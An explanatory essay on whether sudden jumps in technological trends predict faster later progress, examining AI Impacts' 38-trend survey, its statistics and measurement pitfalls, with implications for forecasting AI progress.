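# Do sudden jumps in a technology predict faster progress afterwards?

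## What counts as a jump, and what counts as faster progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, studied the histories of 38 technological trends and noticed that sharp changes in the rate of progress nearly always coincided with sudden jumps in performance. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) wrote that if the relationship is real, anyone who sees a jump faces "a much heightened chance of further fast progress". She added that this was a quick observation, and that people should check it before relying on it.

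In this literature, a trend is any quantity measured over time, such as the top speed of aircraft or the best score of any AI model on a test. A jump is a one-off rise in a trend above the level expected from its past course. A rate change is a lasting change in how fast the trend rises, whether or not its level jumps.

AI Impacts began collecting cases because its researchers wanted to know whether AI would make a large jump on its way to human-level ability. According to the project's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), advanced AI that came in a large jump would arguably be more likely to shift power, arrive sooner than predicted and take people by surprise. In that case, researchers would do better to study preparation and warning signs than to estimate when present trends will reach human level.

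A jump matters more to a forecast if faster progress follows it. A jump that leaves the old rate in place brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time, say six months. A doubled rate halves the wait for each milestone, so it saves more time on later milestones. Forecasters faced this question in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On an index that combines many AI benchmarks, the company's best score rose as much in two months as it previously had in six months or more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on that result, considers whether it was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

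### Four patterns

The table shows an invented quantity that starts at 100 in year 1 and grows by 2 units a year. After year 3, it can change course in four ways. The first row gives the old trend for comparison.

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 138 |
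| Jump, then the old rate | 100 | 102 | 104 | 124 | 126 | 128 | 130 | 156 |
| Rate change, no jump | 100 | 102 | 104 | 110 | 116 | 122 | 128 | 206 |
| Jump and rate change | 100 | 102 | 104 | 124 | 130 | 136 | 142 | 220 |
| Jump, then stagnation | 100 | 102 | 104 | 124 | 124 | 124 | 124 | 124 |

In year 4 every series with a jump stands at 124. An observer can't tell from the numbers up to that point whether a series will be at 124, 156 or 220 in year 20, so a reliable signal would be useful. Early readings can also mislead. The series that speeds up without a jump doesn't overtake the one that jumps and keeps its old rate until year 8. The stagnant series stays ahead of the old trend until year 13, so anyone who compares it only with the old forecast would consider it a success for nine years.

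Statisticians who study new laws and treatments draw the same distinctions. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give a regression equation that covers all four patterns. With the time after the break counted from the break itself, it reads:

Y = a + b·t + c·X + d·(t − t₀)·X

Here Y is the measured quantity, t is time, t₀ is the date of the break, and X is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The old rate is b, the size of the jump is c, and the change in the rate is d. In the table b is always 2. The series that jumped and kept its old rate has c = 18 and d = 0. Its c is 18 because it reached 124 where the old trend would have reached 106. The series with only a rate change, which starts from year 3, has c = 0 and d = 4. The series with both a jump and a faster rate has c = 18 and d = 4, and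 the one that jumped and then stagnated has c = 18 and d = −2. The slope ratio is the new rate divided by the old rate. It is 3 for both series that sped up, 1 for the one that kept its old rate, and 0 for the one that stagnated.

Real trends are rarely so clean, but the land speed record comes close to showing faster progress without a jump. When jet-propelled cars arrived, the record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising 164, but AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress, measured against a straight line through all the records. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, had both a jump and faster progress. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts by what AI Impacts calculated as 140 years of earlier progress, and the rate of improvement went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.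 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, also brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

Whether a jump seems to start a period of faster progress can depend on how long a period is examined. According to Grace, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres. Then, around 2650 BC, the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, 62.5 metres high, and within about a century a run of five record pyramids had reached 146.5 metres. Grace describes this as a change in the growth rate that began with Djoser, which is accurate for that century. But nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years afterwards, so over the longer period it was a burst followed by stagnation. Sustained acceleration should therefore mean a faster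 rate that lasts well beyond the jump itself. No fixed number of years fits every technology, but for a forecaster, the faster rate has to last about as long as the period being forecast.

Whether data show a single jump or faster progress can also depend on which data points are included. In November 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a commentary on it, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz granted that a single jump at Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged, could explain the data from the public models alone. He thought this explanation failed once Anthropic's unreleased models were added, and the estimated rate was then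 about 1.9 times the earlier one.

### Linear and exponential trends

A linear trend gains the same amount every year, while an exponential trend gains the same percentage, so its yearly gains keep growing. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, an exponential trend is a straight line.

Suppose a quantity measures 10, 20, 40 and 80 at ten-year intervals. If we assume linear growth, the gain of 30 units over the first twenty years gives a rate of 1.5 units a year. The last step added 40 units in ten years, which would have taken nearly 27 years at that rate, so it counts as a jump of almost 17 years. Progress also sped up, since the yearly gain rose from 1 unit to 2 and then to 4. If we assume exponential growth, the quantity simply doubled every decade, so there was no jump and no change in rate. The choice of a linear or exponential scale can therefore determine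 whether the same data show both a jump and faster progress, or neither.

The choice of trend greatly affects how far ahead of its time the *Great Eastern* appears. This British steamship of the 1850s seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace puts it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. But the growth of those warships was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper and approaches infinity at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. It could hardly have been further ahead, however large it was, because the curve predicted ships of unlimited size about that many years later.

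In its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts says it treated trends as linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential when in doubt. AI researchers face the same choice with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes the trend roughly straight. A forecaster who fitted a straight line to the raw values would keep finding jumps, because a quantity that keeps doubling will rise above any straight line drawn through its past.

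### Measuring a jump in years

Metres of pyramid and degrees of temperature have no common unit, so AI Impacts converted every jump into time. A discontinuity, in its sense, is the number of years of progress at the past rate that arrived at once, minus the number of years that actually passed. For a linear trend:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly gain − years since the last value

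In the group's own example, the last value was 600 units, five years ago, and the trend had been gaining 2 units a year. A new development now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only 5 have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the researcher uses the old percentage growth rate instead. A gain of 2 units on 600 is a third of one percent a year. Growing from 600 to 800 at that rate would take about 86 years, so the discontinuity is about 81 years.

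Because the elapsed time is subtracted, progress that only catches up with the past trend doesn't count as a discontinuity. If a trend stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in one step, the discontinuity is zero. Dividing by the past rate makes a leap of a given size worth more years when past progress was slower. If the trend in the example had gained half a unit a year, the same 200 units would have made a discontinuity of 395 years.

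AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is 10 to 100 years and large if it is more than 100. The number of years depends on which stretch of the past a researcher takes as the trend. AI Impacts used the average rate of progress between the first and last points of that stretch, rather than fitting a line through all of them, and reconsidered the stretch at each new data point. Its researchers kept the old trend after one surprising point, but after two in a row they usually accepted that a faster period had begun.

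Poor data can also make a discontinuity look large. AI Impacts had figures for European book production only every fifty or a hundred years, and Grace notes that when points are so sparse and noisy, it isn't very surprising for one to land a century ahead of the best-guess curve. So a researcher also judged whether each discontinuity clearly departed from an established trend, and called it robust if it did, whatever its size in years.

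AI Impacts had a formula for jumps but not for changes in growth rate. Grace counted the sharp changes "at a glance" and warned in a note that nobody had measured them carefully.

### Coincidence, prediction and cause

Grace describes when jumps and rate changes happened, then uses this to advise readers on what to expect after a jump. Readers may easily go further and infer that jumps cause changes in the rate of progress. The advice and the causal claim each need separate evidence.

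To show that jumps and rate changes coincide, a researcher would define both in advance, date them separately in trends chosen without regard to either, and compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance. AI Impacts found a matching jump in fourteen of the fifteen trends with a sharp rate change. A forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps come with a sharp rate change, which this figure doesn't measure.

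The share of rate changes that come with a jump can be very different from the share of jumps that come with a rate change. For example, if 1,000 data points include 100 jumps and 10 rate changes, and 9 of those rate changes fall on a jump, then 90 percent of the rate changes come with a jump, but only 9 percent of the jumps come with a rate change. A jump is still informative in this example, because the chance of a rate change at the other 900 points is one in 900, about eighty times lower. Grace's "much heightened chance" would therefore be true. But the stronger claim in the same post's summary, that anyone who experiences a discontinuity has "a good chance" of a new rate of progress, would be false, because the chance is only 9 percent.

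A jump predicts faster progress only if someone forecasting at the time of the jump, with no later data, would do better by raising the expected rate of progress than by keeping the old one. The jump itself must not count as part of the faster progress, or the claim would be true by definition. The fair test is to forecast without the later data and then check the forecast against it. Epoch AI does this when it compares candidate curves for AI progress. Its researchers fit each curve to the data up to some date, measure its errors over the next six months, add one more observation and repeat. A test of Grace's remark would do the same for many technologies, forecasting both after jumps and after ordinary points.

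A jump can be followed by faster progress without causing it. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Aircraft were gaining speed more quickly than ships, but they could not fly far enough to affect the transatlantic record. The first nonstop flight across averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner, and from then on the record could rise as fast as aircraft improved. The switch from ships to aircraft is enough to explain both the jump and any faster progress after it.

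The causal claim is that later progress would have been slower without the jump, all else equal. This is plausible for superconductors, where the surprising discovery of 1986 set off a rapid search through similar materials. Forecasters can use jumps as a signal of faster progress without knowing what connects the two, but they then have to assume that whatever connected them in ships and explosives also does so in AI.

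Evidence for the causal claim is the hardest to get, as a simpler case shows. In their tutorial, Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate their method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. In 59 months of records, hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11 percent relative to the trend before the ban. The law set the date, and the researchers who first studied the ban had decided beforehand, on medical grounds, to look for an immediate drop in level. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that choosing the pattern after seeing the data makes chance fluctuations look like effects. The drop still had another possible explanation, because Italian hospitals had been introducing a new test for heart damage since 2000. The tutorial recommends using a comparison group that the law did not affect.

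Researchers have no independent date for a technological jump, so they identify it from the same trend whose later course they want to explain. Whatever caused the jump, whether new money or a new physical principle, may also speed up later progress by itself. To separate the effect of the jump from the effect of its cause, they would need similar technologies that had the same money or new principle but no jump.

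## A survey of 38 historical trends

AI Impacts initially wanted to find out how often technologies jump at all. Its researchers wanted a starting estimate for AI, which they could then adjust for anything unusual about the field. From 2015 to 2020 they collected and measured historical cases. They had not designed the survey to test for a link between jumps and rate changes, which Grace noticed when she wrote up the results.

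### How AI Impacts chose its trends

The researchers posted questions on Facebook and Quora, asked people they knew, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt turns. They also offered bounties of $50 to $500 for strong historical examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. They received about ninety suggestions. Some named a particular technology, such as the Burj Khalifa skyscraper, and others a whole trend, such as building heights. At the end of 2019, the researchers had yet to start or finish investigating around fifty of them.

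For each case, the researchers looked for historical data on something the innovation might have changed. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, they looked at how many pounds of cotton a worker could gin in a day and how much the ginning cost. Their choice of measures depended heavily on what data they could find. The published survey covers 38 trends in 21 case studies, because many of the case studies include several measures.

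AI Impacts had no formal procedure for choosing cases and went looking for large discontinuities, so it described its sample as probably "heavily skewed" towards them. The share of its trends with a discontinuity is therefore only a loose upper limit for technology in general. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere looked at 50 technologies that he expected to be roughly a random sample, and judged that 4 to 12 of them (8 to 24 percent) had a big discontinuity. In the AI Impacts survey, 32 percent of trends had at least one discontinuity that was both large and robust. The definitions differ, so the two results are only roughly comparable, but one would expect the AI Impacts share to be higher because of how it chose its cases.

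It is harder to tell how this selection affects the link between jumps and rate changes, because it could have two opposite effects and we don't know which is larger. People probably remember a leap that opened an era better than one that led nowhere. If so, the jumps in the survey were followed by more progress than jumps usually are, which makes the link look stronger. A graph can also look abrupt because it bends, without any jump. If people suggested some trends because of a bend alone, the sample has too many rate changes without jumps, which makes the link look weaker.

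### What the survey found

The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. Most of them were not clear departures from an established trend, as the counts from AI Impacts show:

| | All discontinuities | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

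The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can produce a discontinuity in several trends. Ten of the events produced a large robust discontinuity, and another five produced moderate robust ones. The remaining 48 stood out only against trends so noisy, short or sparse that a departure from them was not very surprising. Large robust discontinuities accounted for 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend.

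Grace counted 15 of the 38 trends in which progress sped up or slowed down fairly sharply. In 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She had not measured the changes carefully and warned that her numbers might be a bit off.

Under this wording, any discontinuity counts as a match, including the many that were not robust. One match per trend is enough, so a trend with three sharp changes counts as a success even if two of them came with no jump. A sharp change in the rate can also be a slowdown. Grace's conclusion that a jump raises the chance of further fast progress requires the changes to be speed-ups, but she doesn't give a separate count of those.

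### How surprising the match is

Grace doesn't name the fifteenth trend, the one with a sharp rate change and no matching discontinuity. It is probably the land speed record, which sped up without a discontinuity. If so, the 38 trends divide like this:

| | Sharp rate change | No sharp rate change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one discontinuity | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| No discontinuity | 1 | 17 | 18 |
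| Total | 15 | 23 | 38 |

If the odd trend did have a discontinuity at a different date, the upper row becomes 15 and 5, and the lower row becomes 0 and 18.

Suppose that jumps and rate changes had nothing to do with each other, and that the 15 trends with a rate change were a random draw from the 38. About 8 of them would then have a discontinuity, since 15 × 20 ÷ 38 is 7.9. The chance of drawing 14 or more follows from counting combinations, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n:

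[C(20, 14) × C(18, 1) + C(20, 15)] ÷ C(38, 15) = 713,184 ÷ 15,471,286,560

That probability is about 1 in 22,000, or about 1 in a million if all 15 trends had a discontinuity. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and the result appears to rule out coincidence.

The table does not include timing, however, and Grace observed that the rate changed at the same moment as the jump. This timing adds less evidence when a trend has many jumps. For the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships, 11 of about 25 records count as discontinuities, so a rate change at a randomly chosen record would fall on one of them nearly half the time.

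The calculation also assumes that every trend had a fair chance of showing both a discontinuity and a change in the rate of progress, but some had almost no chance of showing either. The image recognition data covered only the contests of 2010 to 2012, too short a time for a sharp and lasting change in pace to become visible. For seven of the trends, usually because data were scarce, the researchers were mostly judging whether a single development had been abrupt, with little long-term trend to compare it with. They found no discontinuities in those seven, and presumably Grace saw no rate changes there either. Without those seven, the chance of a match as good as hers rises from 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 680.

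#### Trends that share their data

A more serious problem is that several of the 38 trends overlap a good deal, so the survey has fewer than 38 separate pieces of evidence. The overlap remains even though AI Impacts meant to avoid measures very close to ones it already knew to be discontinuous.

Building heights are the clearest case of overlapping trends. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* covers four trends: the tallest structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure ever built (one that needs no guy wires), the tallest freestanding structure still standing, and the tallest building. The first two have the same records until guyed masts took the overall lead in 1954, so they share their first five discontinuities. The Pyramid of Djoser appears in three of the four trends. If Grace saw a rate change there, she counted the same pyramid as three matches.

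The trends differ somewhat from one another. Several record-holding church spires were damaged and not replaced, so for long periods the tallest structure standing was shorter than the tallest ever built. The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889, was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure still standing. The different trends therefore add some information, though much less than the same number of unrelated technologies would.

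Three more trends track the speed of carrying passengers, short messages and military payloads across the Atlantic. Messages travelled with people until the telegraph, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses the passenger data up to that point. Five of the seven discontinuities in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* are also among the six in the military trend, with the same speeds and sizes. The oddest is Columbus's second voyage in 1493. AI Impacts attributes its much greater speed than the first voyage to chance, the crew's experience, and Columbus's intention to reach that destination this time. Because progress before it was so slow, the crossing counts as a discontinuity of 1,465 years. It appears in all three Atlantic trends, so this one voyage accounts for 3 of the survey's 39 large discontinuities.

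A rough way to correct for this is to count each subject once. If the three Atlantic studies count as one subject, AI Impacts covered 19 subjects, 12 of which had a discontinuity in at least one trend. The 14 matching trends may come from as few as six of those 12 subjects, because structure heights and ship sizes supply four trends each and the Atlantic three. In that case, adding land speed makes seven subjects with a sharp rate change, six of which also had a discontinuity. A match that good would occur by chance about one time in seven. If the 14 trends instead come from all 12 subjects, the chance is about 1 in 3,900.

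We can't tell from the published totals where in that range the true value falls. The lower end would be weak evidence that could often arise by chance, while the upper end would still be strong evidence. There is probably some association between jumps and rate changes in these data, but the figure of 1 in 22,000 greatly overstates how sure anyone should be.

### The probability a forecaster needs

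The chance of a jump given a rate change is 14 out of 15, or 93 percent. A forecaster needs the chance of a rate change given a jump, which is lower. How much lower depends on whether one counts trends or jumps.

Of the 38 trends, 15 (39 percent) had a sharp rate change at some point in their history. The share was 70 percent among trends with a discontinuity (14 of 20) and about 6 percent among those without one (1 of 18). This difference is substantial, and it is probably the best support in the survey for Grace's remark.

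But the 70 percent figure describes whole trends, some of them thousands of years long. A forecaster who sees a single jump doesn't know whether it is one that comes with a rate change. The 20 trends with discontinuities had 4.4 each on average, or about 88 in total, and the published numbers show only that at least 14 of these, or 16 percent, coincided with a sharp change in the rate of progress.

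Sixteen percent is a minimum. The maximum is 82 out of 88, or 93 percent, which would require every discontinuity in the 14 matching trends to have come with its own rate change. This can't be close to the truth, because a trend such as warship tonnage, with 11 discontinuities, is very unlikely to have had 11 sharp changes in its rate of progress. The real figure is probably much nearer the minimum, but nobody can calculate it from the totals. A researcher would have to record whether the rate rose, fell or stayed the same after each of the 88 discontinuities, and do the same for ordinary points, since 16 percent could be a large increase over the usual chance or hardly any increase.

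The 93 percent is useful to a historian who knows that progress changed pace and wonders whether to look for a jump. The lower row of the table is useful to someone watching a trend that has never jumped, because at most 1 of 18 such trends had a sharp change of pace, although several had too little data to show one. The 70 percent helps with classifying a technology, because a trend that has jumped at some time belongs to a group in which sharp rate changes were common. Someone revising a forecast the day after a jump has only the 16 percent to go on, and should treat it as a minimum from a selected sample. Grace's counts are compatible with the "good chance" of a new rate that she mentions in her summary, but also with a chance of about one in six.

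### Trends that jump again

Fast progress after a jump could also take the form of another jump, and AI Impacts counted these. Of the 20 trends with a discontinuity of any kind, 14 had at least one more, which is again 70 percent. (The match with the earlier 70 percent is a coincidence, and the two sets of 14 trends need not be the same.) For comparison, 53 percent of all the trends had at least one discontinuity. Some case studies examined only a short period or a single development. When the researchers excluded trends that they had not searched well enough to find a second discontinuity, the 70 percent rose to 78 percent.

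The rate of repetition changes for stricter kinds of discontinuity. Large discontinuities occurred more than once in 67 percent of the trends that had any, robust ones in 25 percent, and those that were both large and robust in only 17 percent, or 2 trends out of 12. Both trends concern crossing the Atlantic. The discontinuities in message speed were the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, and those in the speed of military payloads were the first nonstop flight in 1919 and the first intercontinental missile in 1957. With so few cases, a different judgement about one trend would change the 17 percent figure by eight percentage points.

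The drop from 70 to 17 percent partly reflects how the researchers judged robustness. The Meidum Pyramid came about 1,000 years early by their calculation, only 40 years after Djoser. Grace did not call it robust, because after a leap like Djoser it was unclear what the trend should have been. A jump that closely follows another will often fail her test for this reason, however big it is. So for someone who wants to know whether more big leaps are coming, the 17 percent may be too low, and the 70 percent may be too high because it includes many departures that were small or came from poor data.

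Neither figure has a time limit, which makes them hard to use in a forecast. The discontinuities in the tallest structures, for example, are spread over more than 4,000 years. Sempere's estimate is more suitable because it gives a yearly rate. He estimates that a technology that ever shows a discontinuity has roughly a 1 percent chance of one per year. At that rate, the chance of another within ten years is just under 10 percent. But his figure averages over whole histories, so it would not reflect any tendency for jumps to come close together, as they did with the pyramids and the telegraph cables.

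### Where the jumps are

Some kinds of trend jumped far more than others. AI Impacts separated measures of products from measures of basic technical quantities. It also separated features from performance measures. Features, such as the size of a ship, are good to have but aren't the main goal, while performance measures, such as the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day, are close to the main goal.

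| Type of trend | Example | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities | Discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Ship size | 16 | 13 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Product performance | Cotton ginned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All other types | Total books produced | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 |

The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Product features therefore accounted for 83 percent of the 88 discontinuities. The four trends in structure heights and the three in Atlantic speeds had 41 between them, and including ship sizes brings the total to at least 60.

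Grace points out that product features are relatively easy to measure, so researchers are more likely both to study them and to find jumps in them. This may explain part of the difference. Quantities may also jump more when few people are trying to improve them. AI Impacts found weak support for this in Atlantic travel, where speeds rose in small steps while liners competed for the Blue Riband, the unofficial title for the fastest crossing. Speeds rose in larger steps after aircraft took over and crossing times became less of a goal.

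Any figure for rate changes per discontinuity mostly describes tall structures, big ships and fast crossings, because the discontinuities are unevenly distributed. The figure could be quite wrong for a different kind of trend. An AI benchmark score arguably resembles a performance measure more than a feature, and only two of the survey's six product performance trends had any discontinuity.

The survey also included two trends in AI. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in image recognition in 2012 helped start the current period of AI research, was only a few years ahead of earlier contest results. Neither trend had a ten-year discontinuity, so neither is evidence of what happens to AI progress after one.

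## How the measuring method can create the coincidence

Fisher's exact test put the odds of the coincidence arising by chance at about 1 in 22,000, but the test assumes that a change in the rate of progress cannot by itself produce a discontinuity. The survey's method violates this assumption because AI Impacts calculated every discontinuity from the old rate of progress. When progress speeds up, the next data point lies above the old trend and can count as a discontinuity even if there was no sudden jump.

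### How a bend becomes a discontinuity

Suppose a quantity has been gaining b units a year and the rate then rises to r times b, with no jump. (So r is the slope ratio.) The next observation comes t years after the change and shows a gain of r·b·t units. At the old rate that gain would have taken r·t years, but only t years have passed, so:

discontinuity = r·t − t = t(r − 1) years

The same formula holds for an exponential trend if r compares growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

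A hypothetical quantity starts at zero, gains 1 unit a year for a century and then gains 10 units a year. Someone records it every five years.

| Year | Value | Gain since last reading | Past rate per year | Discontinuity in years | Discontinuity without a new trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 105 | 150 | 50 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 110 | 200 | 50 | 1.43 | 30 | 30 |
| 115 | 250 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 22.5 |
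| 120 | 300 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 18 |

In year 110, the past rate is 150 units over 105 years, or 1.43 units a year. At that rate, a gain of 50 units would take 35 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 30 years. The discontinuities then stop because AI Impacts generally starts a new trend after two in a row. If it had kept the old trend, the first eight readings after the bend would all have counted as discontinuities of at least ten years.

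The graph of this quantity is two straight lines that meet at a corner. In the survey's terms, it has two moderate discontinuities that coincide with a sharp rate change.

If someone had measured the same quantity every year, the data would contain no discontinuities. The first reading after the bend would be 9 years ahead of the old trend, just under the ten-year threshold, and later readings would be less far ahead. So the same history can count as a match or a mismatch, depending on how often someone measured it.

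A real jump behaves differently. If the quantity also jumps by c units, the full formula is:

discontinuity = c/b + t(r − 1)

The first term doesn't depend on t. In this example, a jump of 45 units counts as 45 years whether the next reading comes a month or a decade later, while the part due to the bend shrinks as readings become more frequent. But a discontinuity is a single number, so we can't tell from it how much each term contributed.

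### Sparse data and record series

The longer the gap between observations, the smaller the change in rate that will register as a discontinuity:

| Years between the rate change and the next observation | Slope ratio for a 10-year discontinuity | Slope ratio for a 100-year discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 101 |
| 5 | 3 | 21 |
| 10 | 2 | 11 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2 |

When data points are a century apart, as in part of the book production series, a doubling of the growth rate produces a discontinuity of 100 years. The gaps between records for the tallest structure are even longer. The Washington Monument of 1884 was only 9 metres taller than Lincoln Cathedral, which had set the previous record 573 years earlier. The record height rose on average about 18 percent faster over those centuries than before, and over such a long gap this was enough for AI Impacts to count a discontinuity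 of more than 100 years.

Two of the group's rules for recording data can make steps look larger. If its researchers knew only that progress had happened between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015, so a gradual rise appears as a single step. If an early value was somewhere between 10 and 12, they generally recorded 10, the highest figure they were confident of. The step to the next well-documented value then looks up to 2 units larger than it was. The researchers might note the higher figure where it mattered to the next data point, but the convention still tends to exaggerate steps that follow poorly documented values.

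Most of these trends are record series, which include only new best values, so a jump can itself produce an apparent slowdown. Suppose ship sizes vary around a steady trend and one ship is unusually large. It sets a record far above the trend, and no new record appears until ordinary ships catch up. The series then shows a discontinuity followed by years of no progress. Grace counted sharp slowdowns as well as speed-ups, so she could have counted this as a match.

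The *Great Eastern* is an example. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a study of ships and journeys round the world, Nuño Sempere found that no ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s length until 1899, 41 years after its launch. He uses those 41 years as the size of the discontinuity, so he doesn't need to estimate the past rate of progress. His figure is about a tenth of the 400 years that AI Impacts calculated from the growth of warships.

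### Where a trend starts and when it changes

Researchers used judgement to decide where each trend began, and their choices could create or remove a coincidence between a discontinuity and faster progress. Measured against a single straight line, the land speed record had no discontinuity of ten years or more. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* also divides the data into several lines, which gives four discontinuities, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. The first two fall near the start of the period of faster progress that jet cars brought.

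With the divided trend, land speed would have counted as a match, which would probably have made the total fifteen out of fifteen. Grace explains that the fast records came so close together that none was very far from the average progress up to that time. In the formula, r was very large but t was tiny.

The rule of waiting for two discontinuities in a row before changing the trend can also produce a second large discontinuity straight after a first. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for ships. The researchers measured the 1866 cable against the same trend, so it also came out far ahead, by 1,335 years. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, points out that the first cable worked extremely poorly and the second about as well as a typical good cable of the time. A forecaster between the two dates would have asked how soon somebody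 could get a normal cable working, and would have paid less attention to the old trend.

Later data can also change the size of a discontinuity. When the first aircraft crossed the Atlantic nonstop, it was unclear whether steamship speeds had been growing linearly or exponentially. Later ship crossings showed that the growth was linear. In Korzekwa's example, steamships would have needed 500 years at the linear rate to match the flight, but a forecaster who had assumed exponential growth would have been wrong by much less. AI Impacts published a figure of 351 years for the flight, while an exponential curve through the same ship speeds gives about 100.

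AI Impacts reconsidered the trend at each data point, but its researchers had usually already seen the whole graph. Korzekwa explains that they chose to describe what happened because descriptions are easier to reuse and to compare across technologies, and because they wanted to avoid guessing what an imagined forecaster would have expected. Those are good reasons for a historical survey, but Grace's remark is advice for people who don't yet have the later data.

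Hindsight is a bigger problem for rate changes, because nobody can see one until there are several later data points. Someone who then tries to date the change will naturally put it at the most conspicuous step, which is also where a discontinuity is likely to be. The step can even make the rate look faster when it hasn't changed. If a quantity gains 1 unit a year, jumps once by 45 units and goes back to gaining 1 unit a year, it gains 55 units over the ten years around the jump. On a graph that covers several centuries, this could easily be mistaken for a decade of progress at five and a half times the old rate.

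A date calculated by a formula can also be uncertain. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* repeatedly refitted the trend in AI models' time horizons with random data points left out, and the middle 90 percent of the resulting break dates ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024.

### Trends chosen because they looked abrupt

Where data are sparse, the formula t(r − 1) counts a sharp bend in a graph as a discontinuity too. Each such graph that people picked only for its bend therefore adds a match between a rate change and a jump. These graphs strengthen the apparent link between the two, although they would seem to weaken it.

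Sempere gives a similar warning about his own work. Somebody had suggested the *Great Eastern* to him because it was surprising, so he thought it was weak evidence of how common discontinuities are. He proposed going through lists of engineering fields instead.

Grace reports a pattern that fits this explanation. Her colleagues treated some trends as consistently linear or consistently exponential, and others as switching between the two. All ten switching trends had discontinuities, while the 20 consistent ones were about half as likely to have any. A trend that changes shape will repeatedly depart from whatever line a researcher extends from its past. But a few real jumps could also make a trend's shape hard to identify, so the pattern doesn't show which caused the other.

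### The Royal Navy's ships

Comparing warship sizes with a smooth curve can produce a series of discontinuities. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) covers the Royal Navy's largest class of battleship from 1637 to 1876. Its main measure is an old form of tonnage that estimates cargo capacity from a ship's length and width. The researchers treated growth as linear up to 1804 and exponential afterwards, and found eleven moderate discontinuities.

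They then tried a hyperbola:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c·year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants. If the formula holds, 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line. The line fits fairly well and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. None of the ships was more than ten years ahead of this curve.

On such a curve, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. It equals 1 ÷ (3 × the years left until 1869), which is 0.33 percent a year in 1769, 1.1 percent in 1839 and 3.3 percent in 1859. The average rate since 1637 is always below the current rate, so every new record has a slope ratio above 1 and an apparent lead of t(r − 1) years.

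The *Duke of Wellington*, a ship of 1852, shows how large this effect can be. The previous record dated from 1839. A ship exactly on the hyperbola in 1852 would have been about 43 years ahead of an exponential trend based on average growth from 1637 to 1839. AI Impacts calculated that the real ship was 41 years ahead, so the hyperbola is enough to account for all 41 years.

The hyperbola also has a weakness, the same one that limited the lead of the *Great Eastern*. No ship can be earlier than the number of years left until 1869:

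| Year | Ship | Tonnage | Discontinuity on the linear or exponential trend | Largest discontinuity possible on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1795 | *Ville de Paris* | 2,351 | 31 years | 74 years |
| 1804 | *Hibernia* | 2,530 | 25 years | 65 years |
| 1839 | *Queen* | 3,104 | 41 years | 30 years |
| 1852 | *Duke of Wellington* | 3,759 | 41 years | 17 years |
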